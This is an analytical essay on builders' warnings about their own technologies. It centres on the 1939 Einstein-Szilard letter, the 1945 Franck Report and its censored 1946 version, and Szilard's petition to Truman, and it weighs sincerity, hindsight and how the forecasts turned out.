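# Scientists and engineers who warned about technologies they were building

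## What a builder's warning is and how it can be judged

Since the 1930s, scientists and engineers have several times warned about dangers in technologies they were building. Physicists warned about nuclear weapons, molecular biologists about gene splicing, and a few engineers about power reactors. People at artificial intelligence (AI) companies now warn about their own systems, and Michael Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, likens them to the physicists who built the atomic bomb. The best-known early warning is a letter to US President Franklin D. Roosevelt dated August 2, 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist living in New York, drafted it, and Albert Einstein signed it.

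In a letter reproduced in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein told Roosevelt that physicists would almost certainly soon achieve a nuclear chain reaction in uranium. In such a reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. He thought it conceivable, "though much less certain", that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs. A single bomb, brought in by boat, might destroy a whole port, though it might prove too heavy for an aircraft. Einstein added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating some of the American work.

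Einstein feared a German bomb, and in his letter to Roosevelt he called for more American work on uranium, not a halt. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint a trusted go-between to keep government departments informed, look for a supply of uranium ore and speed up the experiments with private money and the help of industrial laboratories. In *Memorandum of Leo Szilard*, which went to the White House with the letter, Szilard (1939) pressed for a large-scale experiment as quickly as possible. He proposed one restraint, that scientists agree to withhold publication if tests showed that fast neutrons could sustain the reaction, which would make a bomb easy to construct.

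A few terms help in comparing this letter with later warnings. A builder is a person or organization whose own work creates a technology, not an outside critic or a user. Szilard was plainly a builder, but Einstein barely was. *On My Participation In The Atom Bomb Project* (Einstein, 1952) describes his part as a single act, signing the letter. A builder's warning is a statement by a builder, made in public or privately to those in charge, that the technology could cause grave harm. The request is what the warner wants others to do, which may be to delay, regulate, pause or stop, or, as in 1939, to build faster. The sacrifice is what the warner gives up or risks by making the warning, such as a job, a security clearance, research time, money or reputation. Standing is the right to be heard on a question, whereas fame, which Einstein's signature supplied, only makes a hearing more likely.

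### Five questions, put to the letter of 1939

A reader can assess any such case by asking what the builders knew at the time, what they asked for and through which channel, what they gave up, how others judged them then, and how the danger turned out.

In 1939 the builders knew very little about Germany, though they knew a good deal about neutrons. On March 3 Szilard and a colleague, Walter Zinn, had seen uranium give off neutrons as it split, roughly two for each one absorbed. Nobody had yet made a chain reaction. Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi thought for a while that they had shown a mixture of uranium and water would sustain one, until a visitor pointed out their mistake. In July Szilard's hopes rested on simple calculations about graphite. He and Fermi also disagreed about how seriously to take the prospect of a chain reaction. Fermi called it a "remote possibility",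 and when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. As Szilard (1968) tells the story in *Reminiscences*, both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner reached Roosevelt through a private channel they found by chance. They first went to Einstein because he knew the Queen of the Belgians, whose country controlled the rich uranium mines of the Congo. An acquaintance then led Szilard to Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to Roosevelt, who offered to deliver a letter by hand. Two approaches to the Navy had already failed. When the White House approach also stalled, Szilard sent a journal a paper in February 1940 on how to make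 a chain reaction with graphite. Through Einstein and Sachs, he told the government that the paper would be published unless officials took an interest. They called a new meeting, and the journal held the paper back.

It is harder to judge how much a builder sacrificed by giving a warning. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent the radium for his experiment and had no post at Columbia University once his three months as a guest ran out. Yet the warning eventually brought him a job. In November 1940 Columbia put him on the payroll under a government contract worth $40,000. Szilard's notes, *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967), explain that his salary was deliberately low, at $4,000 a year, because he had helped persuade the government to spend the money and the work might come to nothing. He evidently realized that the job could make his warning look self-interested.

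Officials were lukewarm. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a history from the US Department of Energy, says Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about funds, but was persuaded over breakfast the next day. He set up a committee, which met on October 21. Szilard wanted only the government's endorsement, so that he could raise money from foundations. The Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, lectured the visitors on how morale rather than weapons wins wars. Wigner replied that in that case perhaps someone should cut the Army's budget, and Adamson told them they could have their $2,000 for graphite. The promised sum grew to $6,000, which arrived the next spring. As Szilard remembered it, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 until that money arrived.

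The letter bears on both a German bomb and an American one, so the danger has two outcomes to consider. Germany never built a bomb, and Cameron Reed (2025), reviewing *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, puts its scientists "nowhere close" to one. The United States did, but historians disagree about how far the letter contributed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) calls it vital. Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time without it. Roosevelt's committee mostly produced reports, and by early 1941 it had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. The push came later that year from Britain, where a similar committee judged the job much easier and sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to say so. Wellerstein's account is more convincing because he follows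 the decisions one by one, while the museum mostly infers the letter's influence from the order of events.

In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, the book Reed reviewed, Mark Walker finds it hard to imagine Washington spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without the German uranium project and credible reports of it. If he is right, the letter's warning about a German bomb, which many people repeated over several years, did much to produce the American one. Einstein wrote in 1952 that when he signed the letter he had been well aware of the danger to all mankind if the experiments succeeded, but had seen no other way out.

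### Three charges against builders

People who warn about their own work often meet three objections. One is that they have no authority on policy, and some builders have said this of themselves. By July 1945 Szilard was trying to prevent the bomb's use on Japan, and his friend Edward Teller, a fellow physicist, declined to help. Teller (1945) wrote in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* that the accident of having worked out "this dreadful thing" should not give the scientists a voice in how to use it. A month earlier, in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and two other leading project scientists had disclaimed any special competence in the political, social and military problems of atomic power, though they had just advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The objection has more force against some parts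 of a warning than others. A physicist has an obvious claim to be heard on whether a bomb could wreck a port, and a much weaker one on whether to drop it.

Builders who warn are also accused of serving their own interests. The letter of 1939 is open to this charge because Szilard was asking for help with his own experiments. A clearer case came in June 1942, when Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory and later signed the panel's report, wrote that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs on America in 1943. He had no access to intelligence about their work and assumed that they knew what the Americans knew. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, judges his fear genuine but also self-serving, because it encouraged more effort toward Compton's own goal. Builders also face this charge when they propose to write their own rules.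 During the gene-splicing dispute of the 1970s, a critic quoted in Time's *Doomsday* said this was probably the first time "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade".

The remaining charge is that builders would stop if they believed their own warnings. Teller held himself to that standard. He wrote that he would quit if Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were sound, and that he hardly thought he would start protesting. But the charge holds only if stopping would reduce the danger. Someone who expects a rival to go ahead regardless can fully believe a warning and keep working, as Szilard did in 1939. The question is then whether the rival really exists and whether the builder's own work speeds the rival up.

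### Sincerity and truth

All three charges concern the person who warns, and none of them settles whether the danger is real. Whether someone believes their own warning is a separate question from whether the harm would happen. Fermi and Szilard were both sincere about the chain reaction, but they could not both have been right about the odds. Compton sincerely believed his warning in 1942, but he was wrong.

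Cost is evidence about sincerity, and some invented numbers show how much. Imagine 200 builders, of whom 100 privately believe that their technology is dangerous and 100 do not. An observer who knows nothing else about one of them should put the chance that he or she is sincere at 50%. Suppose now that a public warning costs almost nothing, and that 80 of the sincere builders give one along with 60 of the insincere, who like the attention or hope for friendly regulation. Of the 140 people who warn, 80 mean it:

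80 / (80 + 60) ≈ 57%

The warning has hardly moved the estimate. Resigning is expensive, so suppose that only 20 of the sincere builders do it, and 2 of the insincere:

20 / (20 + 2) ≈ 91%

This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, to counts of people. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a sincere person is to act that way than an insincere one. The ratio is 4 to 3 for the warning that risks little and 10 to 1 for the resignation. If ten insincere builders resigned rather than two, because they had quarreled with the boss or had a better offer, the 91% chance that a resigner is sincere would drop to 67%. The circumstances of a resignation therefore deserve a close look.

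The same numbers bear on the charge that builders who believed their own warnings would stop. In this example, four out of five sincere builders stay in their jobs, so 80 of the 178 who stay are sincere. Staying therefore lowers the estimated chance that a builder is sincere only from 50% to about 45%. It would prove bad faith only if nearly all sincere builders left, and that claim needs a separate argument.

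Neither the 57% nor the 91% is the probability that the technology is dangerous. A person who gives up a career over a hazard is equally sincere whether or not the hazard is real. To judge whether a sincere warning is true, an observer has to know what evidence the builder had and how reliable that kind of evidence is.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

The outcome is often a poor test of a warning. Rabi's reply to Fermi shows why. If ten people each warn of a separate disaster that has a ten percent chance of happening, about nine of them will look foolish later, though all ten may have been right to speak. Wellerstein argues that fear of a German bomb was reasonable until 1942, when the United States and Germany were in similar positions. That year the Americans moved toward production, and the Germans decided that the effort was too great for them. British intelligence had concluded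 by the end of 1943 that the German program was going nowhere, and the American investigators who followed the armies into Europe reached the same view in November 1944. A warning that was sound in 1939 was out of date five years later. Einstein afterward said that he would never have lifted a finger had he known that the Germans would fail, but nobody could have known that when he signed.

A harm may also fail to occur because someone heeded the warning. In the spring of 1940 Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, a figure that anyone planning a reactor would want. Szilard asked him to keep it secret. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of their department sided with Szilard, and Fermi did not publish the figure. At the end of the war the Germans were still trying to complete a reactor that used heavy water instead of graphite. We can't know whether Fermi's figure would have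 helped them, and it is just as hard to establish what would have happened without any other precaution that seems to have worked.

Later success can also make a warner seem more foresighted than he was. Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but his scheme relied on a kind of nuclear reaction that nobody had observed, and his favored element, beryllium, turned out to be stable. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, and within weeks he heard that German chemists had split uranium. Wellerstein told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that people who took Szilard for a crank in the mid-1930s were perhaps accurate.

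Memory also distorts the record, so letters and memos from the time are usually better evidence of what builders believed than their later recollections, including Szilard's tapes of the 1960s. After Hiroshima, hidden microphones recorded ten German scientists interned in an English country house as they discussed why they had built no bomb. Walker describes how Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had worked on the uranium project, began to argue that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, "on principle". Another internee privately called this absurd.

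Historians can examine only well-documented warnings this closely, and these are not a random sample of builders' warnings. Szilard kept his correspondence in folders marked "History". The American government inserted copies of Einstein's letter into many early copies of its official report on the bomb, which Wellerstein suggests helped to justify the weapon by tying it to a famous pacifist. Builders who raised a worry with a supervisor and then let it drop left few records, as did those who were afraid and said nothing. The share of famous warnings that proved right is therefore a poor estimate of the odds that the next one will be right. Even Fermi's briefing of the Navy in the spring of 1939 survives in Szilard's account mainly as a secondhand story about a telephone call in which a Navy adviser asked who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist.

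## The Franck Report, June 1945

By the spring of 1945, the bomb project that Szilard had struggled to start was within months of producing a weapon. Germany, the country he had feared, had surrendered, but Japan was still fighting. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) advised the US government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed first demonstrating it to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island. They finished the secret sixteen-page report on June 11, eight weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

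James Franck, a refugee from Germany with a Nobel Prize in physics, chaired the group of seven. The others were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard. They all belonged to the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, whose name was a cover for its work making the bomb's fuel. Rabinowitch wrote the draft, though he later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb.

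By June 1945, the Chicago scientists had time to think. Their laboratory had started up the first reactor in December 1942, in squash courts under the university's stadium, and much of the work then moved elsewhere. Vaynman notes in *Nuclear Time Capsule* (2005) that Los Alamos was racing to finish the bomb in June 1945 while work in Chicago had slowed. Michael Krepon makes a similar point in Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011), adding that the Chicago scientists' distance from their colleagues at the other sites left them more room for second thoughts. The seven were therefore not a fair sample of opinion across the project, since a physicist at Los Alamos with the same doubts had a deadline to meet.

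### How the report reached Washington

The group was responding to a recommendation that officials had already made. In early May, Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up the Interim Committee, with President Harry Truman's approval, to advise on the use of the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. Stimson chaired the committee, whose members included Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research; Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard; and James Byrnes, who represented Truman and soon became Secretary of State. Four scientists advised the committee as its Scientific Panel. They were Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Chicago's director, Compton.

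The committee may have had little left to decide. Compton thought it "a foregone conclusion" that the bomb would fall on Japan, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, later said the committee was meant less to give advice than to show the public that the War Department had not made the decision alone. On June 1 the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

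Compton briefed his Chicago staff the next day. He wanted the project's scientists to have a large part in the decision, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, and his briefing led to the meetings that produced the report nine days later.

Franck took the report to Washington himself on June 12. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Compton attached a note complaining that the report overlooked "the probable net saving of many lives" and failed to recognize that, if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next.

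Compton's complaint about lives was only partly fair. The Franck Report mentioned the American lives that bombing might save and argued that the loss of trust abroad might outweigh them, but it gave no figures for either. His other point, about warning the world, was stronger. A demonstration would have provided a warning, but the report also considered keeping the bomb secret for years, which would have provided none. Even so, Compton urged Stimson to study the report (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*).

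Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report, but his assistant George Harrison summarized its main arguments for him in a memo of June 26. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *To Demonstrate, or not to Demonstrate?*, nobody told Truman that a demonstration was an option. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that the scientists were behind "a kind of soundproof wall", because they could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody but never got a reaction.

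The authors risked little by writing the report. They kept to secret channels and stayed in their jobs. Groves already had Szilard under surveillance.

### The argument

Franck and his colleagues began by disclaiming any authority on national and international policy. They asked to be heard only because, for five years, they had been a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". That was hard to dispute in June 1945, when secrecy kept nearly everybody else out of the discussion.

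The Franck Report then argued against several ways the United States might stay safe without a treaty. Secrecy would help for only a few years, because the basic science was common knowledge, British scientists knew most of what the Americans knew, and Soviet physicists had understood the implications by 1940. Trying to control the world's uranium would fail too, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and almost certainly had large deposits. A bigger arsenal would not protect American cities either. An enemy afraid of falling behind might strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in the cities, and much of the country's population and industry was concentrated in a few metropolitan areas. The remaining choices were an international agreement or moving people and industry out of the big cities.

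The Franck Report argued that other countries would want an agreement to prevent nuclear war, because the Soviet Union too would dread losing Moscow and Leningrad. According to the report, only a lack of trust stood in the way, so how the United States first revealed the bomb could decide whether an agreement was possible.

The Franck Report questioned whether other governments would trust an American offer to give up the bomb under an international agreement if the United States had built it in secret and suddenly released it on a city. It compared the bomb with poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used. Polls showed that Americans opposed using gas even to shorten the war with Japan. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb before representatives of the United Nations, so that America could then say that it had the weapon, had not used it and was ready to renounce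 it. It accepted that the bomb might later be used against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate a chosen area.

The Franck Report argued that if no international agreement was possible, an arms race was coming and the United States should want it to start as late as possible. The project had so far depended on separating the rare isotope uranium-235, at huge expense, but it was about to start turning common uranium and thorium into bomb material. The report predicted that this would provide a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, it was better for rivals to enter the race only reluctantly, "on the basis of guesswork", without knowing that a bomb would work, and dropping one on Japan would show them that it did.

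Surprise use therefore looked bad whether or not agreement was possible. But a demonstration in front of invited foreigners would remove the doubt just as surely. The Franck Report conceded in its summary that, if the chances of international control were slight, "even their early demonstration may be contrary to the interests of this country". The wording differs between copies, and *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes a passage that asked leaders to weigh the pros and cons of "a prearranged demonstration" along with those of use against Japan.

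The Franck Report also gave two reasons against waiting. Without a demonstration, the public might not pay for more research, and enough information might leak to start other countries working on the weapon while the American program languished. Other nations might also come to distrust a country that kept developing the weapon in secret. The report left open whether these risks outweighed the benefit of a longer head start.

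Their reasoning covers three courses of action, judged by their effect on the arms race and on the war:

| Course of action | If agreement is possible | If agreement is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb Japan without warning | Destroys the trust an agreement needs | Starts the race early, but may help end the war |
| Demonstrate the bomb first | Gives agreement its best chance | Starts the race just as early |
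| Keep the bomb secret for now | Risks distrust if word gets out | Lengthens the American lead |

A demonstration is the best of the three options only if there is some hope of international agreement. Without that hope, it may be the worst, because it would start an arms race and lose any help bombing would give in ending the war, unless seeing the explosion persuaded Japan to surrender.

How much hope would justify a demonstration rather than silence? Let p be the probability that agreement is possible. Let G be the gain from demonstrating instead of staying silent if it is, and L the loss from doing so if it isn't. A demonstration is the better bet when

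p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

A 25% chance of agreement is enough if the gain is three times the loss, but the chance has to be better than even if the two are equal. The Franck Report gives no probability, but it calls the problem of control difficult and "soluble", and it describes a treaty as the only protection short of rebuilding the country. Its recommendation of a demonstration follows from those judgments. An official who gave a treaty one chance in twenty could accept every other step of the argument and still want to keep the bomb secret or use it on Japan.

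Truman's advisers had different hopes for the bomb. In May Stimson described America's position toward Moscow as a "royal straight flush". On June 6 he and Truman agreed that any atomic partnership with the Soviet Union would depend on settlements in Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. The historian Martin Sherwin, as summarized by Burr, observes that the Chicago group and Truman's circle both expected an atomic attack to shock the Russians but disagreed about what effect the shock would have.

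### How much of this was new

The Franck Report said that "no paper agreement can be sufficient", but it only sketched how control might work. Inspectors living at the mines could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to separate bomb material on a large scale. This would be simple, but it would also prevent nuclear power. An arrangement requiring more trust would allow unlimited production and track every pound of uranium. Countries might also agree to dilute purified material with other isotopes. It would still work in engines, but nobody could use it in bombs without first spending two or three years working out how to purify it again.

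Officials had already heard much of the general case for international control. In a memorandum of September 1944, which Burr includes in his collection, Bush and Conant had warned Stimson that secrecy would not protect the American lead for long, that countries might race to arm themselves, and that preventing this would require shared information and foreign inspectors. Members of the Interim Committee had also discussed inspection before the Chicago group finished its work, according to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*. Vaynman says that neither the committee nor its panel seriously considered the report's recommendations on international control. That may be true of the report, but officials had discussed the idea itself. The Chicago scientists added the claim that the first use of the bomb could ruin the chances of control.

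### Why builders might hesitate

The Franck Report says that readers may find it strange that scientists who had started the project were reluctant to use the bomb on the enemy. It explains that they had worked so fast because they feared that Germany had the skill to build a bomb and no scruples about using it. This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, since the scientists could arm against Germany without agreeing to use the bomb on Japan.

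The Franck Report doesn't explain why the Chicago scientists kept working once Germany was beaten. It says they had lived in constant apprehension of German progress "to the last day of the European war". American investigators had by then known for months that there was no German bomb to fear, so the news had evidently not reached Chicago, or had not convinced anyone there. Germany surrendered a month before the report, but the scientists did not offer to stop. They wanted the United States to keep its lead if no treaty came.

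Another objection was that Congress and the public had paid for the project and might want to see a return. The Franck Report again cited poison gas to show that people could accept a weapon kept for extreme emergencies, and it promised peacetime benefits such as power and radioactive materials. Franck and his colleagues had an interest in this part of the argument, since their case for postponing a demonstration assumed "ample support" for further work in their field. But the ore rationing they proposed would have deprived that field of nuclear power, so self-interest doesn't explain the report very well.

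### The Scientific Panel's reply

The four-member Scientific Panel gave its advice on June 16, and Oppenheimer signed for the group. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) acknowledged that scientists on the project disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others stressed that military use could save American lives, and cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel felt closer to the second group. It could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", and it recommended direct military use.

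The Chicago group had wanted a demonstration mainly to make a treaty possible, whereas the panel mainly considered whether it would make Japan surrender. A demonstration that didn't bring surrender could still have helped make a treaty possible. The panel touched on the treaty question when it leaned toward the view that immediate use would "improve the international prospects", but it gave almost no argument for this. Compton's cover note supplies one possible reason, that only use in war would show the world what another war would mean.

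The panel recommended telling Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, about the bomb before using it, and inviting their suggestions for cooperation. On this point its advice was bolder than what Stimson was getting from his committee, and Franck's group would have welcomed it.

The panel ended by disclaiming political and military expertise, and said that scientists had "no proprietary rights" over atomic energy. Its members added, however, that they were among the few citizens who had been able to give these problems careful thought. Franck's group had said nearly the same about itself, so the two groups claimed similar authority even though they reached different conclusions. Yet the panel had just answered a political and military question when it judged whether an explosion in a desert would make a government surrender.

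After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the same four men wrote to Stimson again. They told him that they could propose no effective military defense against atomic weapons and that the nation's safety could rest only on making future wars impossible, which is where the Franck Report had started in June.

### Objections to a demonstration, and the decision

Lawrence himself had suggested a demonstration to the Interim Committee on May 31. The Department of Energy's history lists the objections that led to its rejection: the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners of war into the area, and the weapon would lose its shock value.

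The worries about prisoners and aircraft apply to a blast over Japanese territory that the United States had announced in advance, but not to a test in a desert or on an island out of Japan's reach. A dud would have been embarrassing anywhere, though the risk looked smaller after July 16, when the project exploded a plutonium device in New Mexico. The loss of shock is the hardest objection to answer. Observers in a desert would have seen an immense flash and a cloud, but no ruined city, and they would have had to convince leaders in Tokyo who were not there.

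Franck and his colleagues named no site or date for a demonstration and did not discuss what would happen if the bomb failed. They questioned how much using the bomb on a city would achieve, since ordinary air raids would already have reduced most of Japan's big cities to ashes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016) says they argued that the military benefits would likely be small. Their report was more guarded and allowed for "perhaps important tactical results".

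On June 21 the Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice to bomb an urban and industrial target at the earliest opportunity and without warning. It also recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the weapon at the upcoming Potsdam conference, where Truman only hinted at it. Six days later Bard, a member of the committee, asked for a preliminary warning to Japan so that the United States would keep its position as a "great humanitarian nation". John McCloy, Stimson's assistant secretary, recalled after the war that at a White House meeting on June 18 he too had proposed revealing the bomb to Japan, and that Byrnes had blocked the idea. The surviving minutes contain hints of a discussion of the bomb but no record of it. Meanwhile, Szilard turned from reports to a petition.

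### How the forecasts turned out

The Franck Report predicted that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, a little over four years after Hiroshima. The prediction was better than the Interim Committee's, which put the American lead in production at three to ten years, and it held up better than Groves's strategy. According to Wellerstein, Groves thought that controlling the world's ore, even more than secrecy, was the key to an American monopoly, and he worked hard to gain control of thorium supplies.

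The Franck Report was right partly by luck. It did not account for the spies who had already passed American bomb designs to Moscow. The spying also weakens the report's case for silence, which depended on rivals having to guess, because Soviet scientists were guessing much less than the Chicago scientists supposed.

The forecast that other nations would draw even in eight to ten years is harder to judge, because the Franck Report did not define drawing even. The Soviet Union tested a true hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the United States, so it had nearly caught up on schedule in the type of weapon it could build. Its stockpile was still much smaller and did not match the American one until the late 1970s.

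The Franck Report greatly underestimated the power of the bomb. It predicted that in ten years a bomb with 20 kilograms of active material might work at 6% efficiency, meaning that 1.2 kilograms would split. Each kilogram that splits releases roughly as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT, so the result would be about 20,000 tons. The arithmetic was right, but the Hiroshima bomb exploded with a force of about 15,000 tons only eight weeks after the report. The Nagasaki bomb reached about 21,000 tons with less than a third of the material that the report had assumed. The Chicago laboratory made fuel and did not design weapons, which may explain the mistake. The report also did not describe the hydrogen bomb, although Oppenheimer had told the Interim Committee that he thought one possible. The hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1952 was about 500 times as powerful as the bomb the report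 had forecast for 1955.

The Franck Report calculated how widely the United States would have to scatter its cities to protect against atomic attack. It estimated that an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles, so the country would be safe if no area that size held enough people and industry to be worth attacking. The report considered this feasible because the United States covered "about six million square miles", but the true figure, even with Alaska, was under four million. It admitted that the difficulties were staggering, and the country never scattered its cities.

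International control never came about either. The United States relied instead on the threat of retaliation, which the Franck Report had rejected because fear of falling behind might tempt an enemy to strike first. The report said an arms race was "likely to lead" to war. More than eighty years later, no nuclear power has attacked another with nuclear weapons, which counts against the forecast, though one outcome can't settle it. Vaynman calls the report prescient about the spread of nuclear weapons, which seems right about secrecy but too generous about what the spread would lead to.

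The Franck Report's guesses about opinion were mixed at best. It said Americans were unlikely to support the first use of such an indiscriminate weapon if they understood its effects. Most Americans approved of the bombings in polls that August, though few could have known much about the effects by then. The report also called it doubtful that the first bombs could break Japan's will. Japan surrendered within days of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the Soviet declaration of war, which came so close together that historians still argue over how much each contributed. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Soviet declaration provoked a much more decisive response in Tokyo than Hiroshima had.

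The Franck Report's central claim, that surprise use of the bomb would wreck the chance of a treaty, is impossible to check. The United States bombed Japan without warning and no treaty followed, as the report had warned, but there would also have been no treaty if Stalin had never been willing to sign one.

### The censored version of 1946

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the report, as part of a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. An officer who passed on the request believed the scientists wanted to show they had recognized the political problems before the bombs fell. In February the Army gave Rabinowitch a list of eight changes, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which he edited, printed the altered text in May.

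A few of the censor's changes had some technical excuse. He removed references to thorium, perhaps because Groves was secretly buying it. The Franck Report had called the bomb "a million times more destructive" than a rocket bomb, and he changed "million" to "thousand". Wellerstein suspects that the larger number hinted too strongly at the hydrogen bomb. Neither number fits the bombs of 1945, which were some 15,000 to 20,000 times as powerful as a German V-2 rocket carrying about a ton of explosive.

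Other cuts were plainly political. The censor struck out a statement that the way America revealed the bomb might be of "fateful importance", and another that surprise use might destroy all chance of a treaty. He also removed the closing plea to treat the use of the bomb as a matter of long-range national policy. The Franck Report had said that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", and he softened this to "considerations, merely, of military tactics", possibly out of irritation. Readers in 1946 could still follow the case against surprise use, but without some of its bluntest statements, while Congress debated who should control atomic energy.

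A censor inked over one sentence of the Franck Report and typed a row of x's across it. The sentence followed the passage about Germany's lack of moral restraint, and Wellerstein could not find it in any published version. In 2014 he found an original in the National Archives and managed to read the sentence, which warned that early, unannounced use of the bomb "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany". He is unsure only of the word "nascent", and he could see no security reason for the cut. The censor also changed "million" to "thousand", and Vaynman in 2005 and Krepon in 2011 both quoted the report with the altered number.

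## The Szilard petition and the Chicago poll, July 1945

Szilard had helped write the Franck Report, but by early July 1945 he no longer believed that arguments about strategy would keep the government from bombing Japanese cities. He decided that the project's scientists should at least go on record against the bombing on moral grounds, and he drafted a petition to President Truman. The final version, which Truman never saw, asked him not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms. About 70 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it.

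In the spring of 1945, before the petition, Szilard wrote a memorandum warning Roosevelt about the danger of an arms race with Russia, but Roosevelt died before Szilard could deliver it. Truman's staff sent Szilard to South Carolina to see Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. As Szilard remembered the meeting, Byrnes hoped the bomb would make Russia easier to manage in Eastern Europe, and asked how anyone could expect Congress to fund more atomic research if it saw no results from the two billion dollars already spent. Byrnes also said General Groves had told him that Russia had no uranium. Szilard left thinking that the world might be better off if he had gone into American politics and Byrnes had studied physics in Hungary.

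### The drafts of July 3 and July 17

In the July 3 draft of his petition (*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, 1945), Szilard called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He pointed out that American planes were already attacking Japan with methods that Americans had condemned when Germany used them on England. He ended by asking Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". In an earlier, less absolute paragraph, he wrote that an atomic attack could not be justified, at least not unless the United States announced its terms and gave Japan a chance to surrender. He added that if Japan still refused, the United States might have to re-examine its position.

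Some colleagues told Szilard they would sign something milder, so he rewrote it. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 17, left out the annihilation of cities and the comparison with German air raids. It moved the condition into the request itself, asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed terms and had refused them. If Japan did refuse, it asked Truman to make the decision himself, with the moral responsibilities in mind. Szilard added a warning that American cities would be in constant danger if rival powers had the bomb without any control, and an argument that America's lead brought with it "the obligation of restraint".

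Compton later wrote that the July 3 draft had called for outright rejection of the bomb and that other scientists had forced Szilard to back down. Kirstein (2001) compared the drafts in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* and concluded that both opposed the bomb only conditionally and differed mainly in tone. Neither draft was absolute, as he says, but he understates the change in the request. An official who read only the last paragraph would have found a ban in the July 3 draft and a condition for use in the July 17 version.

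The United States arguably met part of that condition. The Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration on July 26, and Japan had not accepted them when the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6. Whether the terms were public "in detail" is debatable, because the declaration left the emperor's future open. It threatened "prompt and utter destruction" without mentioning an atomic weapon, but Szilard had not asked for a warning about the weapon or for a demonstration.

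### Who signed

Szilard recalled about 53 signatures on the July 3 draft, while the surviving record has 59. At the time, he reported 67 signatures on the July 17 version, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History gives 69, and the full list of names has 70. Kirstein attributes the confusion to the signatures being spread over nine copies, each with two to fourteen.

The petition's 70 signers included Wigner, Walter Bartky, who was the laboratory's assistant director, and the head of its biology division. Ten were women, and about 20 were research assistants or had "junior" in their job titles. Szilard and Nickson were the only signers among the seven people who wrote the Franck Report. Franck had told Szilard that he agreed with the petition but would sign only if it went through official channels. Szilard reluctantly accepted this condition, but Franck's name is not on the list.

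Szilard remembered that hardly any chemists signed the July 3 draft. When he asked them why, they told him that the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. At least 18 of the 70 people who signed the milder July 17 version worked in chemistry, so the new wording seems to have won some chemists over. It also seems to have lost him signers from other fields. If hardly any chemists signed the July 3 draft, several of its 59 signers must have declined to sign again, because at most 52 of the later signers worked outside chemistry.

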